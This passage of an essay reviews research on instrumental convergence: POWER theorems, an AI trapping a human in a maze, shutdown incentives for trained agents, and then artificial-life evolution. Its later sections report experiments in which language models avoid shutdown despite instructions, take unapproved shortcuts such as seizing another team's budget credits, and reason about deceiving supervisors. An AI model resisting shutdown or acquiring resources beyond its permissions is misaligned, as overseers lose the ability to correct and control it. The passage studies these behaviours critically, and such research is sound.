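The fee also protects small regions better than large ones. Suppose *a* holds *n* 0s and *h* holds *n* 1s, with *n* even. The agent scores *n*/2 if it leaves *h* alone and *n* − *t* if it enters at a fee of *t*, so it enters whenever *t* is less than *n*/2. With 40 bits in each region, the fee of 3 that kept the agent out before would no longer do so, and only a fee of 20 or more would remove the incentive to enter. A designer who tests a barrier in a small world could therefore wrongly conclude that it will work in a larger one.

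Some seemingly important changes make no difference here. For example, if energy spoiled unless used in the next step, the agent would still score 4 by burning one bit in *h* and flipping one in *a* at each step.

These variants show that rules can remove a motive for taking things, but not that ordinary rules do. In each case where the motive disappears, the rules make energy unnecessary, unrewarding to take, impossible to move or hard to reach. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could fairly reply that Earth is not like this. But designers of simulated worlds choose such rules all the time, often for convenience.

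### Worlds where no choice closes off more than another

The theorems of Turner and colleagues depend on structure in another way, because they apply only in worlds where some choices leave an agent more options than others. If every choice left the same number of options, agents would lose this reason to avoid shutdown.

In a tree with constant branching, every state leads to the same number of new states, and no two paths meet. If the tree never ends, the part ahead of each state has the same shape. When the rewards of the states are independent random numbers from the same distribution, an optimal agent can expect the same future total wherever it is. Every state then has equal POWER, and no move is better than another for most goals.

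A designer can easily turn an ordinary world into a tree. *MDPs are not subjective*, another post by Turner, quotes a critic who imagines a student recording every action in a blog that no one reads. If the designer counts the blog's text as part of the state, two histories that would otherwise end in the same state end in different ones, because their blog entries differ.

The structure of the world matters most when an agent can die. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step. In the ordinary version, pressing buttons after death does nothing, so a dead agent has only one future. But if a log continues to record which button the agent picks, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states ten steps after its death, the same number as for a living agent. Death then no longer reduces the number of futures, so under most reward functions over these states, the agent no longer has a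 reason to avoid it.

The post argues against the critic's conclusion that POWER depends on arbitrary choices about what to include in the state, unless one chooses the distribution of rewards with care. Turner had once agreed with the critic. Anyone who trains a policy must choose its inputs and possible actions. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, these choices and the dynamics of the task together determine the state graph, the map of which states lead to which.

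Turner would reject, for example, the suggestion that the "game over" screen in Pac-Man is secretly five googolplex different states, because that is a factual claim about the game's encoding and it is false. If it were true, most reward functions would favor dying immediately, because the agent would have so many end states to choose from.

This answers the charge that the graph is a matter of opinion, but it doesn't fully answer a stronger objection the critic made in a longer exchange with Turner. One can add a log to any world without changing what the agent can do there. The critic argued that if POWER then becomes equal everywhere, the measure is at fault, because survival and resources are still useful. In a deterministic world with reversible dynamics, the present state contains enough information to recover past actions, except when two actions have the same effect. A sufficiently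 detailed model of a physical world might therefore be a tree even without an added log.

Turner accepted that POWER becomes equal and thought this was the right answer. Once the log is part of the state, the average includes goals about the log, and an agent that only wants a certain sequence of entries can produce it as easily dead as alive. If the average includes only reward functions that ignore the log, the original tendency to avoid shutdown returns. He also pointed out that the log is physically strange, since it keeps recording an agent's choices after the agent has been blown up. An ordinary security camera would not have this effect, because a dead agent cannot influence the recording.

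They also disagreed about a chatbot whose text keeps appearing in the world whatever happens, even after the customer closes the browser. The critic thought that if the chatbot's reward were the money the customer pays, the best text might be one that hacks the customer, spreads to most of the world's computers and prevents anyone from interfering. Turner answered that this example involves one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence concerns most of them. Since nothing in this world can expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to produce text, he saw no reason for most goals to favor texts that lead to a takeover.

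The main disagreement is about how to weight different goals. Turner's theorems give a goal about the exact contents of a log the same weight as any other. The critic wanted to give more weight to simple goals, which people are more likely to build into a machine, and expected the usual reasons for gathering resources to still hold under that weighting. Turner agreed that one can calculate POWER that way but did not think the result was obvious.

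Both are partly right, because the tree can come about in two ways. In one, the world's physics lets no event ever stop the agent from acting, which removes a reason to stay alive. In the other, the world keeps a log that nothing reads. The log gives the agent no new abilities and only adds things it might want, so it matters only if some agent in that world could want them. In the foraging worlds described earlier, agents live and reproduce on energy, water and biomass, so a log of their actions would not change what is worth having.

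Turner has since shown that the range of possible goals matters even when the graph stays the same. In one example, an agent can go left, where there are two possible final states, or right, where there are three. If each state can have its own reward, his theorem guarantees only that going right is optimal for at least half of the ways to rearrange any set of rewards. The guarantee rises to two-thirds if the reward depends only on the shape drawn in the final state, because the right side has circles and stars while the left has only triangles. If goals can depend on the complete history of actions and observations, the tendency disappears. The rules of a world therefore don't determine by themselves how strong the incentive is, so a claim about them should also say what the agents could care about.

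### Two agents in a maze

In all of these examples, only one agent makes plans. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, calculated what happens in a maze when a second agent is present and one rule about the agents' bodies changes. The maze has 31 open cells on a 7-by-7 grid.

Harris had already calculated a lone agent's POWER in this maze in the first post of the series. A very short-sighted agent has the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends, because only the cells it can reach next matter. A far-sighted agent has the most near the center of the maze. A central junction is at most seven steps from any cell, while one of the outlying junctions is at least ten steps from the far corner. Harris noted that if power concentrates in fewer places as agents look further ahead, several agents might compete for those places.

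The two-agent version includes a human, H, and a powerful AI, A. H learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions while A moves at random. The researchers then freeze H's policies, so H can't adapt to A's strategy, and A learns the best response to each policy for many random reward functions of its own. This order reflects an assumption that an AI learns so much faster than a human that the human's behavior seems fixed by comparison.

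Harris and Suo next calculate each agent's POWER for every pair of positions, averaged over both sets of goals. The goals are independent, so knowing one agent's goals doesn't help predict the other's. They then compare the two agents' POWER across all pairs of positions. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

When the agents may share a cell, there are 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of positions. When they may not, there are 31 × 30 = 930, and either agent can block a corridor by standing in it. The researchers ran both versions with short-sighted agents, whose discount factor was 0.1, and with far-sighted ones, whose discount factor was 0.99. They found these correlations:

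| Discount factor | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking makes the short-sighted agents' interests less opposed and the far-sighted agents' interests more opposed.

The effect on short-sighted agents arises because they lose POWER when they stand close together. Harris and Suo compare two positions in which H stands in the same cell. In one, A is next to H in a corridor, and in the other, A is at a junction. When the agents can pass through each other, H's POWER is 0.680 with A in the corridor and 0.653 with A at the junction, so H is better off when A has fewer options. When the agents block each other, the order reverses, with 0.640 for the corridor and 0.651 for the junction, because A in the corridor is in H's way. A also loses POWER when H is next to it. Both agents therefore have reason to keep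 their distance, and this shared interest partly offsets the opposition between them.

A dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze also matters to far-sighted agents. With blocking, H has unusually little POWER in two cells of this corridor when A is near enough to close the exit, and A has its highest POWER anywhere in the maze in those same positions. Harris and Suo noticed that this pattern appears fairly abruptly as the discount factor rises above 0.9. A trap benefits an agent for as long as the other agent stays inside, so an agent that looks only a step ahead places little value on it.

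Trapping H also restricts A's own movement, because A has to stand at the mouth of the corridor to keep H in. In a comment on the first post, Harris explained that A would rather keep its own options open than close the trap, but still values being able to close it. So the high figures reflect the value of having that choice, and don't mean that A would trap H under most goals.

The negative correlations in the version without blocking come from what the agents want, in particular from the assumption that each cares where the other stands. Harris and Suo attach each reward to a pair of positions, so when A takes a step, H faces a new set of rewards for every cell it could move to, even though A can't touch H. If each agent cared only about its own cell, neither could affect the other, just as in Turner's divided universe. H's POWER would then depend only on where H stood and A's only on where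 A stood, and the correlation across all 961 pairs would be exactly zero, even though the agents still shared a maze.

Comparing the two columns gives better evidence for the structural view, because the maze and the way of choosing goals stay the same while a rule about bodies changes. But the effect of this rule can't be separated from the planning horizon. With blocking, the correlation is about −0.45 for both kinds of agent. The rule raises the correlation for one kind and lowers it for the other because their correlations differed without blocking.

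These figures are all calculated state values, not records of how trained agents behaved. The researchers used value iteration, an algorithm that computes the exact best policy when the rules are known. A learner that had to discover the trap by trial and error might never find it. The correlations also weight every pair of positions equally, including pairs that agents would rarely reach. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation", and they report the abrupt change above 0.9 without showing the data. In their early tests, the way A moved while H was learning affected the results fairly strongly, and H might be much harder to trap if it had learned alongside an opponent that used the corridor.

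Others can check this because Gladstone AI, where Harris and Suo did the work, later released the code as POWERplay. It comes with finished example runs, and its developers hoped that a graduate student who knew some Python could start reproducing the experiments within an hour. The original experiments used uniform random rewards and a ban on sharing cells. Harris and Suo suggested trying sparser rewards and more realistic physical interactions. Harris also proposed tracking POWER along an agent's route. He expected it to rise as the agent heads for a junction and fall as the agent commits to a destination, because reaching a goal requires giving up options.

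The maze contains no food, energy or tools, so position is the only thing worth holding. In a world that does contain goods, agents can help each other overall and still compete for particular items. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, who may help each other so much that their POWER is positively correlated over the game as a whole. But if one of them mines a block of gold, the other can't mine it.

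## The view that the learner and its training decide

The agents in the Bit Universe, the divided universe and the maze all choose perfectly, and their goals were either assigned or drawn at random. Agents in real simulations get their aims and habits from training, and may not learn to recognize the incentives around them. Turner and colleagues knew of this gap and left it to future work to extend their theorems from optimal policies to learned ones. On the view that the learner and its training decide, a world's incentives are little guide to how trained agents will behave until someone has extended the theorems.

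### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Power can be useful to an agent that never pursues it, as the bank example showed. Thorstad adds that an agent can also pursue some power without pursuing catastrophic amounts. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs the much stronger claim, called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents are likely to seek things such as power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want to be paid, but hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, partly because most people wouldn't enjoy it.

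The same gaps exist in a foraging world. Evidence that food helps a forager with nearly anything doesn't establish that the forager will gather more than it needs, and evidence that it gathers a surplus doesn't establish that it will drive every other agent off the grid.

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent may not pursue something useful because pursuing it has drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it takes too much time and would probably fail. Some reply that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. The rules of a simulated world fix how much energy a raid uses, but not whether the raider minds giving up whatever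 else it could be doing.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the earlier point about agents with several goals to survival. An agent's goal of staying switched on may conflict with its goal of respecting the wishes of people who want to switch it off. This is a good objection to the verbal argument, but it is weaker against the theorems because they use a single reward function that already combines everything the agent cares about.

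### Dreamland and other objections to the theorems

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that they establish the wrong premise. The theorems show that most reward functions give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. This helps explain why people might be unable to stop an agent that already has a harmful plan, but it doesn't show that an agent would have such a plan. A high POWER doesn't show this either, because an agent could want to be well placed to save the whales. Tarsney defends a version of instrumental convergence, but he also doesn't try to defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

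Another objection is that the threat might be easy to fix. In the small world with two rooms and a shutdown state, one could replace the shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large set of states that the agent can never leave but in which it can move from any state to any other. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that at least as many reward functions favor entering Dreamland as favor entering either room.

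When a very far-sighted agent's reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutting down is the best choice for about 24% of reward functions. If a Dreamland of 97 states replaces the shutdown state, entering it is the best choice for about 97% of reward functions.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have a simple way to keep agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep are much alike and value all the Dreamland states about equally. Dreamland would then be no more attractive than a single shutdown state, but counting states would no longer predict what the agent does.

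Turner would probably take the first option, since he accepted a similar conclusion about the log that keeps recording after an agent's death. But it is less of a practical fix than it sounds, because adding Dreamland to a world attracts only agents that care about the differences between its states, and an agent that lives on plants has no reason to care. The 24% and the 97% come from the same map of states and the same rules of movement. They differ because one agent distinguishes among sheep and the other doesn't, which presumably depends a lot on training.

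Thorstad's remaining objection is to the permutations. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each inner state on the left at 2 and each inner state on the right at 1, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with a 2 would make it go left, and swapping the 3 with a 1 would make it go right. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the number of swaps that would change its choice doesn't affect what it does.

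The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Thorstad doubts this for any agent that learns values reasonably well. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, that preference is not a matter of luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things that person could do does not make them more likely to prefer a crime, although most permutations of their values would then favor one.

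How far this applies to machines depends on how training works. As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a model says it would do may differ from what it does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes how the two could differ. A policy with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior. This would earn it high reward, so training would reinforce the goals that led it to seek reward. Training would still determine the outcome, but it would make power-seeking more likely.

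### Keeping options open without disempowering anyone

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, has random desires. Gallow gives each way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies Sia. These numbers are independent and have the same average, with values above and below it equally likely. Sia maximizes expected utility.

Gallow proves that in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. With three or more actions, and values drawn from the same normal distribution, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds a bias toward preserving desires, at least in simple cases, and a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. There is no general bias toward survival, resources or technology.

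The bias toward later choices can be large. Suppose Sia sees one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and Sia's values for them are independent draws from one distribution, the first prize is the best 10% of the time, so Sia waits on day one the other 90%.

Gallow gives two reasons to doubt that this bias would motivate an agent to remove anyone who could interfere. First, other agents create decisions as well as obstacles, so a future without them may contain fewer choices. Second, a bias toward choices that might lead to more choices differs from a bias toward choices that certainly will.

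Gallow's example is Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so Sia is more likely to play. Suppose the game stops after two rounds at most, and the five ways it can end have independent, normally distributed values. Sia then plays the first round about 64% of the time. This is slightly less than two-thirds, the share of plans that begin with playing, because playing leaves more to chance.

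An agent that keeps its options open may therefore take reckless risks with its own life. The example assumes that a bullet in round one is as likely to please Sia as any other outcome. That is reasonable if we know nothing about Sia's desires, but it fits hardly any agent in a foraging world. Evolution removes lineages that are indifferent to dying, and an agent with a long task needs to survive to finish it. So Gallow's result mostly counts against the claim that rationality alone leads an agent to seek survival, whatever it wants.

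The result about pairs of actions is also weaker than it sounds. Of any two complete plans for the prize game, each is equally likely to be the better one, yet nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. Similarly, most of the best plans in some world could begin with gathering resources even if no plan was favored over any other. In a comment on a draft, Gallow replied to a case of this kind that two biases conflict. More plans include the early step, but those plans also leave more to chance, and Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger. Gallow invited anyone who disliked how the draft assigned probabilities to desires to propose another way.

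### From optimal agents to trained ones

Random desires are an odd model of a machine trained for a purpose. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises this objection against the theorems in general, arguing that they assume almost nothing about designers, when the interesting question is what happens given the choices designers will actually make.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) is the main attempt to fill this gap. For a trained agent, many reward functions would make everything it did in training optimal, and these form the *training-compatible goal set*. The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit the agent's training behavior perfectly, and they lead to different behavior only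 if the coin is moved.

Next, Krakovna and Kramar put the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training does not determine the value of the states ahead, so any reshuffling of their rewards gives a goal that still fits the training history. The counting argument can therefore apply again in new states, even though training has narrowed the range of goals in familiar ones.

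The count works by swapping rewards. In their setup, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. Suppose the agent can either stay in one state forever for a reward of 1 per step or shut down for a single reward of 12. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and staying is worth 120, so the agent stays. Every goal that favors shutdown has a swapped version like this for each state the agent can keep returning to. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, which is at least half for one state and at least 90% for nine.

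Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result:

- The agent learns a goal, which one can represent as a reward function.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
- The world has finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent is far-sighted enough that returning to a state is worth more than one visit.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.

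The proof depends mostly on the assumption that the goal is picked at random, which Thorstad disputes. A learner that generalizes at all will treat new states somewhat like the old states they resemble. If the agent obeyed many shutdown requests in training, a goal of obeying them in new states too seems much more likely than a goal that assigns unrelated values to every new state, but the proof gives both goals the same weight.

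The ban on returning to familiar states also matters for simulated worlds. A forager that moves to a grid with slower regrowth still meets plants, neighbors and empty tiles. If its new world contains even some of the states from its old one, the theorem no longer applies as stated, although a weaker version might. The rule that the agent receives a reward for shutdown only once also makes shutdown unattractive from the start. If rewards could be negative, an agent that expected only negative rewards would prefer a state that ends them. Dreamland is a problem here too, because the proof requires shutdown to be a single state that the agent visits once.

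Even so, the result answers the objection that training must have selected harmless goals if the agent behaves well. Good behavior in training rules out many goals, but a large majority of those that remain can still favor resisting shutdown in a situation outside training. The result does not directly cover gathering resources.

### One test, differently trained models

An ideal experiment on how much training matters would hold the task fixed and vary only the training. The closest experiments use language models. In 2025, He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning makes these models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It contains 76 written scenarios in which a model might evade shutdown, hack computers, copy itself, hide what it does, pretend to be aligned or deceive people. Another model judges the answers.

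In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the 76 scenarios to 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favor answers that ranked higher in paired comparisons (preference training). Finally, it went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker marks answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. The table gives some of these stages.

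| Version of the model | Answers with instrumental reasoning, of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final release | 9 | 11.8% |

The scenarios and the system prompt never changed, so the differences come from training. The rate rose early and then fell below where it had started, which doesn't fit the simple idea that reinforcement learning increases power-seeking. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training with a checker for mathematics or code does little to encourage self-preservation or deception. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family also ended lower, going from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final release, but the researchers did not test its intermediate versions.

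The final drop is better supported than the peak. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final release, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final release. However, the rates exaggerate the drop because they count every answer that scores at least 0.5 out of 1. The average score fell only from 0.303 to 0.224. The paper gives the p-value for the drop as 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the main text.

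The decline may also be due to the researchers' cap of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per response. If later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have run out of room before they proposed anything. The evidence also comes from the stages of a single training pipeline, which differ in their data as well as their method.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, compared three versions of the Qwen3 model on the same scenarios. The base version had only learned to predict text, the Instruct version had also learned to follow instructions, and the Thinking version had learned to reason at length. Each prompt ended with a short passage that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to act or told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. For the 30-billion-parameter models, the rates of instrumental answers were:

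| Version | Encouraged to protect itself | Told to accept being overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The added passage changed the answers far more than the choice of version did, which counts against the view that training installs a fixed desire for power. But training strongly affected the size of that change, which was 35 percentage points for the base model and 79 for the Instruct model. So these models seem to have learned a readiness to do as the prompt suggests more than a drive for power. The experiment had no neutral prompt for comparison, and Hoscilowicz's percentages exclude the nonsensical answers that base models sometimes gave.

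Both experiments score what models write about imaginary situations, whereas *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses a program to check what they do. It gave ten models working tools and seven office-like tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run over budget, and the agent can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases. Their rate was 17%, compared with about 2% for the other eight models.

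The tasks and the software around the models were identical, so the learner clearly matters. But these models differ in size and design as well as training, and nobody outside the companies can say which difference is responsible. The same experiment also supports the structural view, because the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points (33 more cases in 210 runs) when the researchers blocked the approved procedure and left the shortcut as the only way to finish the job.

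Models can respond very differently to the same instruction, as a shutdown experiment that Thorstad discusses shows. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

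### What the view predicts

If the learner and its training determine how an agent behaves, differently trained agents should behave differently under the same world physics. The structural view can explain a weak version of this prediction just as easily, because agents with different planning horizons face different incentives even under the same regrowth rule.

The stronger version concerns agents that have the same best policy. Suppose two foragers gain equally from every plant, plan equally far ahead and live on the same grid, but one was trained where hoarding helped and the other where food spoiled. If the learner and its training decide how an agent behaves, the first should hoard more, even on a grid where hoarding is useless. If the foragers keep learning there, the gap should shrink as they adapt to the new rewards, so the test works best soon after the move or with agents that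 no longer learn. None of the language-model experiments meets this standard, because none establishes that the models it compares had the same objective.

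## Does conserving matter change what evolves?

Comparisons between language models are hard to interpret because nobody can establish that the models share an objective. Evolving programs avoid much of this difficulty. In a world with no designed reward, a variant spreads if it leaves more copies than its rivals, so when a habit of taking things from others spreads, it is usually because the world's rules favor it. Several artificial-life researchers think conservation of matter is one of the most important of these rules. If nothing can create matter, a growing creature has to get it from its surroundings, and other creatures' bodies are an obvious source.

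### Free matter in Tierra and Avida

In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a block of computer memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions, so it could hold at most about 750 copies of that ancestor. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running for a short time. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray compares processor time to energy and memory to material or space. Random copying errors create variants. When memory fills up, a routine that the University of Delaware Messenger calls the "reaper" deletes the oldest programs or those that make the most errors.

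Avida works in a similar way, but a program can also speed up its own reproduction by solving computational problems the user has chosen. Building material is unlimited in both systems, so programs compete only for time and space.

Taylor argues that when matter is free, programs don't have to compete for it to survive. A program gains no material by killing its neighbor, so there can be no food chains, and the pressure to evolve weapons and defenses is weak or absent. Taylor also expects species to depend on one another more when matter is conserved, because one species' waste or body becomes another's food. The lack of this dependence probably helps explain why evolution stalls in worlds where matter is free. In Tierra, for example, every run eventually reached a state in which new variants made no difference to selection.

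But Taylor lists other possible causes, including small populations, a fixed set of ways to interact, and bodies whose basic design cannot change. Tierra has all of these limits, so its stalling isn't evidence for any one of them. *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution* (2024) asks more generally whether constraints on a system could help explain open-ended evolution, since researchers have been better at finding mechanisms that generate new states than ones that generate new rules.

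Arms races don't require conserved matter either. Taylor describes how Karl Sims evolved creatures with simulated bodies to fight in pairs over a cube, and counts these contests among the most impressive results in the field. Competition for a cube that only one creature could have was enough to produce an arms race. However, Sims rewarded the creatures for winning, so conflict was part of their goal from the start.

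It is also debatable whether Tierra lacks a fixed total. Its memory has a fixed size, so once it is full every birth requires a death, much as if the programs shared a limited stock of material. But the reaper selects which program dies, and no program can take another's space, because Ray gave each one an analog of a cell membrane that protects its instructions from its neighbors. Had Ray conserved instructions but kept the membrane, the programs would still have been unable to take instructions from each other. So Taylor's struggle over building material requires both a limited supply of material and a way to take it from others.

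### What parasites take

Programs in Tierra can't eat each other, but they do exploit each other because of how they find their own instructions. A jump instruction in most machine code contains a numerical address, but in Tierra it contains a short pattern of 0s and 1s, such as 0001. The system then searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, here 1110. If the program doesn't contain that pattern, the nearest match may be in a neighboring program. A short program without copying instructions can therefore reproduce by running those of a longer program next to it. Such parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

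A parasite harms its host only indirectly, because the parasite's offspring fill up memory and the reaper kills the host sooner. It does not damage the host's code or use the host's processor. Hosts then evolved immunity, and parasites evolved ways around it.

When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite instead of the parasite. In Ray's runs, hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. The uniform communities that remained evolved programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats then invaded the groups.

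Ray (1996), in *Ecological Evolution*, lists two resources that programs exploit in one another: processor time and the information in their code. Many programs can use the same code, but a processor step spent copying one program can't copy another. Processor time is therefore a rival resource, and hyper-parasites seized it in a world that didn't conserve matter. Taylor's argument explains why Tierra has no predators that feed on bodies, but programs can still evolve to seize whatever else is scarce.

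Tierra's known innovations, including parasitism and programs' optimization of their own code, still evolved after three of four sources of bias in its evolutionary dynamics were removed. Hickinbotham and Stepney (2015) identified the four biases in *Environmental bias forces parasitism in Tierra*, and ran version 6.02 of Tierra both in its original configuration and without those three.

This result seems to conflict with the paper's title. If parasitism persists without three of the biases, none of those three is necessary for it. The remaining one might still force it, or the biases might affect how soon or how often parasites appear. The title is more clearly right about the search rule, which sends a program into its neighbors' code whenever it finds no match in its own. Ray expected this, writing that the operating system and the instruction set together determine which relationships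 are possible, including predator and prey.

Parasites also appear under quite different rules. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, note that parasites emerge readily in models and laboratory experiments on the RNA world, a proposed early stage of life based on self-copying molecules. These parasites would drive everything extinct unless compartments or spatial patterns held them back. So exploitation seems to require very little from a world's physics, but the physics can determine whether the exploited population survives.

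### Two measures of evolutionary activity

An evolving world without a goal has no score, so researchers measure how its variants spread. *Flow-Lenia* uses two measures of evolutionary activity. Both keep a running total for each variant, reset it to zero if the variant dies out, and add up the totals of all living variants.

Count-based activity grows at each step by the variant's current mass, *M*:

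*a*(*t*) = *a*(*t* − 1) + *M*(*t*)

Non-neutral activity, which Droop and Hickinbotham proposed in 2012, grows only when the variant's share of all the mass, *s*, has risen since the previous measurement. If *T* is the total mass in the world, then

*a*(*t*) = *a*(*t* − 1) + *T* × [*s*(*t*) − *s*(*t* − 1)]²

Suppose a world contains 1,000 units of matter and one variant has held all of it from the start. Count-based activity grows by 1,000 per step, the fastest growth possible with that much matter. Non-neutral activity stays at zero because no variant's share ever rises. The two measures therefore give opposite results for a complete and lasting monopoly, the outcome that people worried about power would most want to detect.

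Non-neutral activity also gives more weight to sudden change. A variant that jumps from 10% to 30% of the mass in one step adds 1,000 × 0.2² = 40. The same gain in four equal steps adds 4 × 1,000 × 0.05² = 10, so the result depends on how often one measures.

Neither measure shows whether a variant spread by copying itself faster, lasting longer or destroying its rivals. High evolutionary activity is therefore not evidence of power-seeking, although power-seeking is unlikely to be found in a world where nothing spreads.

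### Conserved instructions in Stringmol

*Conservation of Matter Increases Evolutionary Activity* (Hickinbotham and Stepney, 2015) tested conservation in Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are strings of characters that work as small programs. The alphabet has 33 characters, 7 of them functional (Stringmol worksheet, 2011). Molecules drift in a container, collide and sometimes bind, and a flow of energy lets bound pairs react. Molecules also decay, so any type that isn't replicated disappears. Unlike a program in Tierra, a string copies other strings that bind to it, which may or may not be of its own type.

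Hickinbotham and Stepney added conservation of opcodes, the single instructions that make up the strings, and measured evolutionary activity in three experiments. They first varied the number of opcodes in the system and found that activity was highest at a particular concentration. A very large stock would never run out, so the system would behave much as if opcodes were not conserved. If activity falls above the best concentration, then shortage itself must contribute to evolutionary activity.

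Another experiment searched for the mix of opcodes that produced the most activity. Activity rose, as expected, since the search kept whatever raised it. More interestingly, each search passed through a wide variety of mixes, and separate searches ended with different ones, so there seems to be no single mix that high activity requires.

They also noticed that some opcodes were rare in the highly active mixes. To test whether the rarity mattered, they supplied more of those opcodes, and activity fell. This is the most convincing of the three results, because it shows that adding material can make evolution less active.

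Hickinbotham and Stepney conclude that conservation creates an important evolutionary pressure. But their interventions changed how much of each opcode there was, and a designer could make an opcode equally scarce without fixing the total, by slowly adding new copies while old ones decay. The experiments therefore give more direct evidence that shortages of building material raise activity than that a fixed total does. They also don't establish that strings evolved to break each other up for parts.

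### Varying the supply in Avida

Shortage can have similar effects without conserved matter. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues varied the flow of resources into Avida. They kept the population size fixed and the world uniform, so larger populations or local differences could not explain the appearance of new species. The number of species was highest at an intermediate supply.

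Chow and colleagues attribute this to an advantage of being rare. For example, suppose two resources each arrive at 100 units per step, and 150 programs use one while 50 use the other. Each member of the larger group gets 0.67 units and each member of the smaller group gets 2, so a program that switches to the less popular resource nearly triples its intake. The advantage disappears once the groups are equal, and both kinds persist. When resources are very plentiful, programs presumably have all they need, so switching gains them little. When resources are very sparse, the benefit of being able to use one may not outweigh the effort required.

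*Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* describes a later model that reproduced only half of this result. With a high inflow, the model produced about one type of organism, and the number of types rose as the inflow fell. In Avida and in experiments with bacteria, the number dropped again at the lowest inflows, but in this model it didn't.

In both, organisms adapted to shortage by specializing, which reduces competition, whereas people often expect scarcity to lead to learned aggression. But Avida's programs had little opportunity to rob each other, so their peaceful response may reflect the actions available to them more than the effects of scarcity.

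### Matter that moves instead of growing

Flow-Lenia allows a more direct comparison, because its predecessor, Lenia, is nearly the same world without conservation. In Lenia, each cell of a grid contains an amount between 0 and 1. The program takes a weighted average of the amounts around a cell and converts it into a growth value between −1 and 1, which is highest when the average is close to a set value. It then adds a small fraction of the growth value to the cell and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. If a cell contains 0.5, its growth value is 1 and the fraction is 0.2, the cell goes up to 0.7 without taking the extra 0.2 from other cells.

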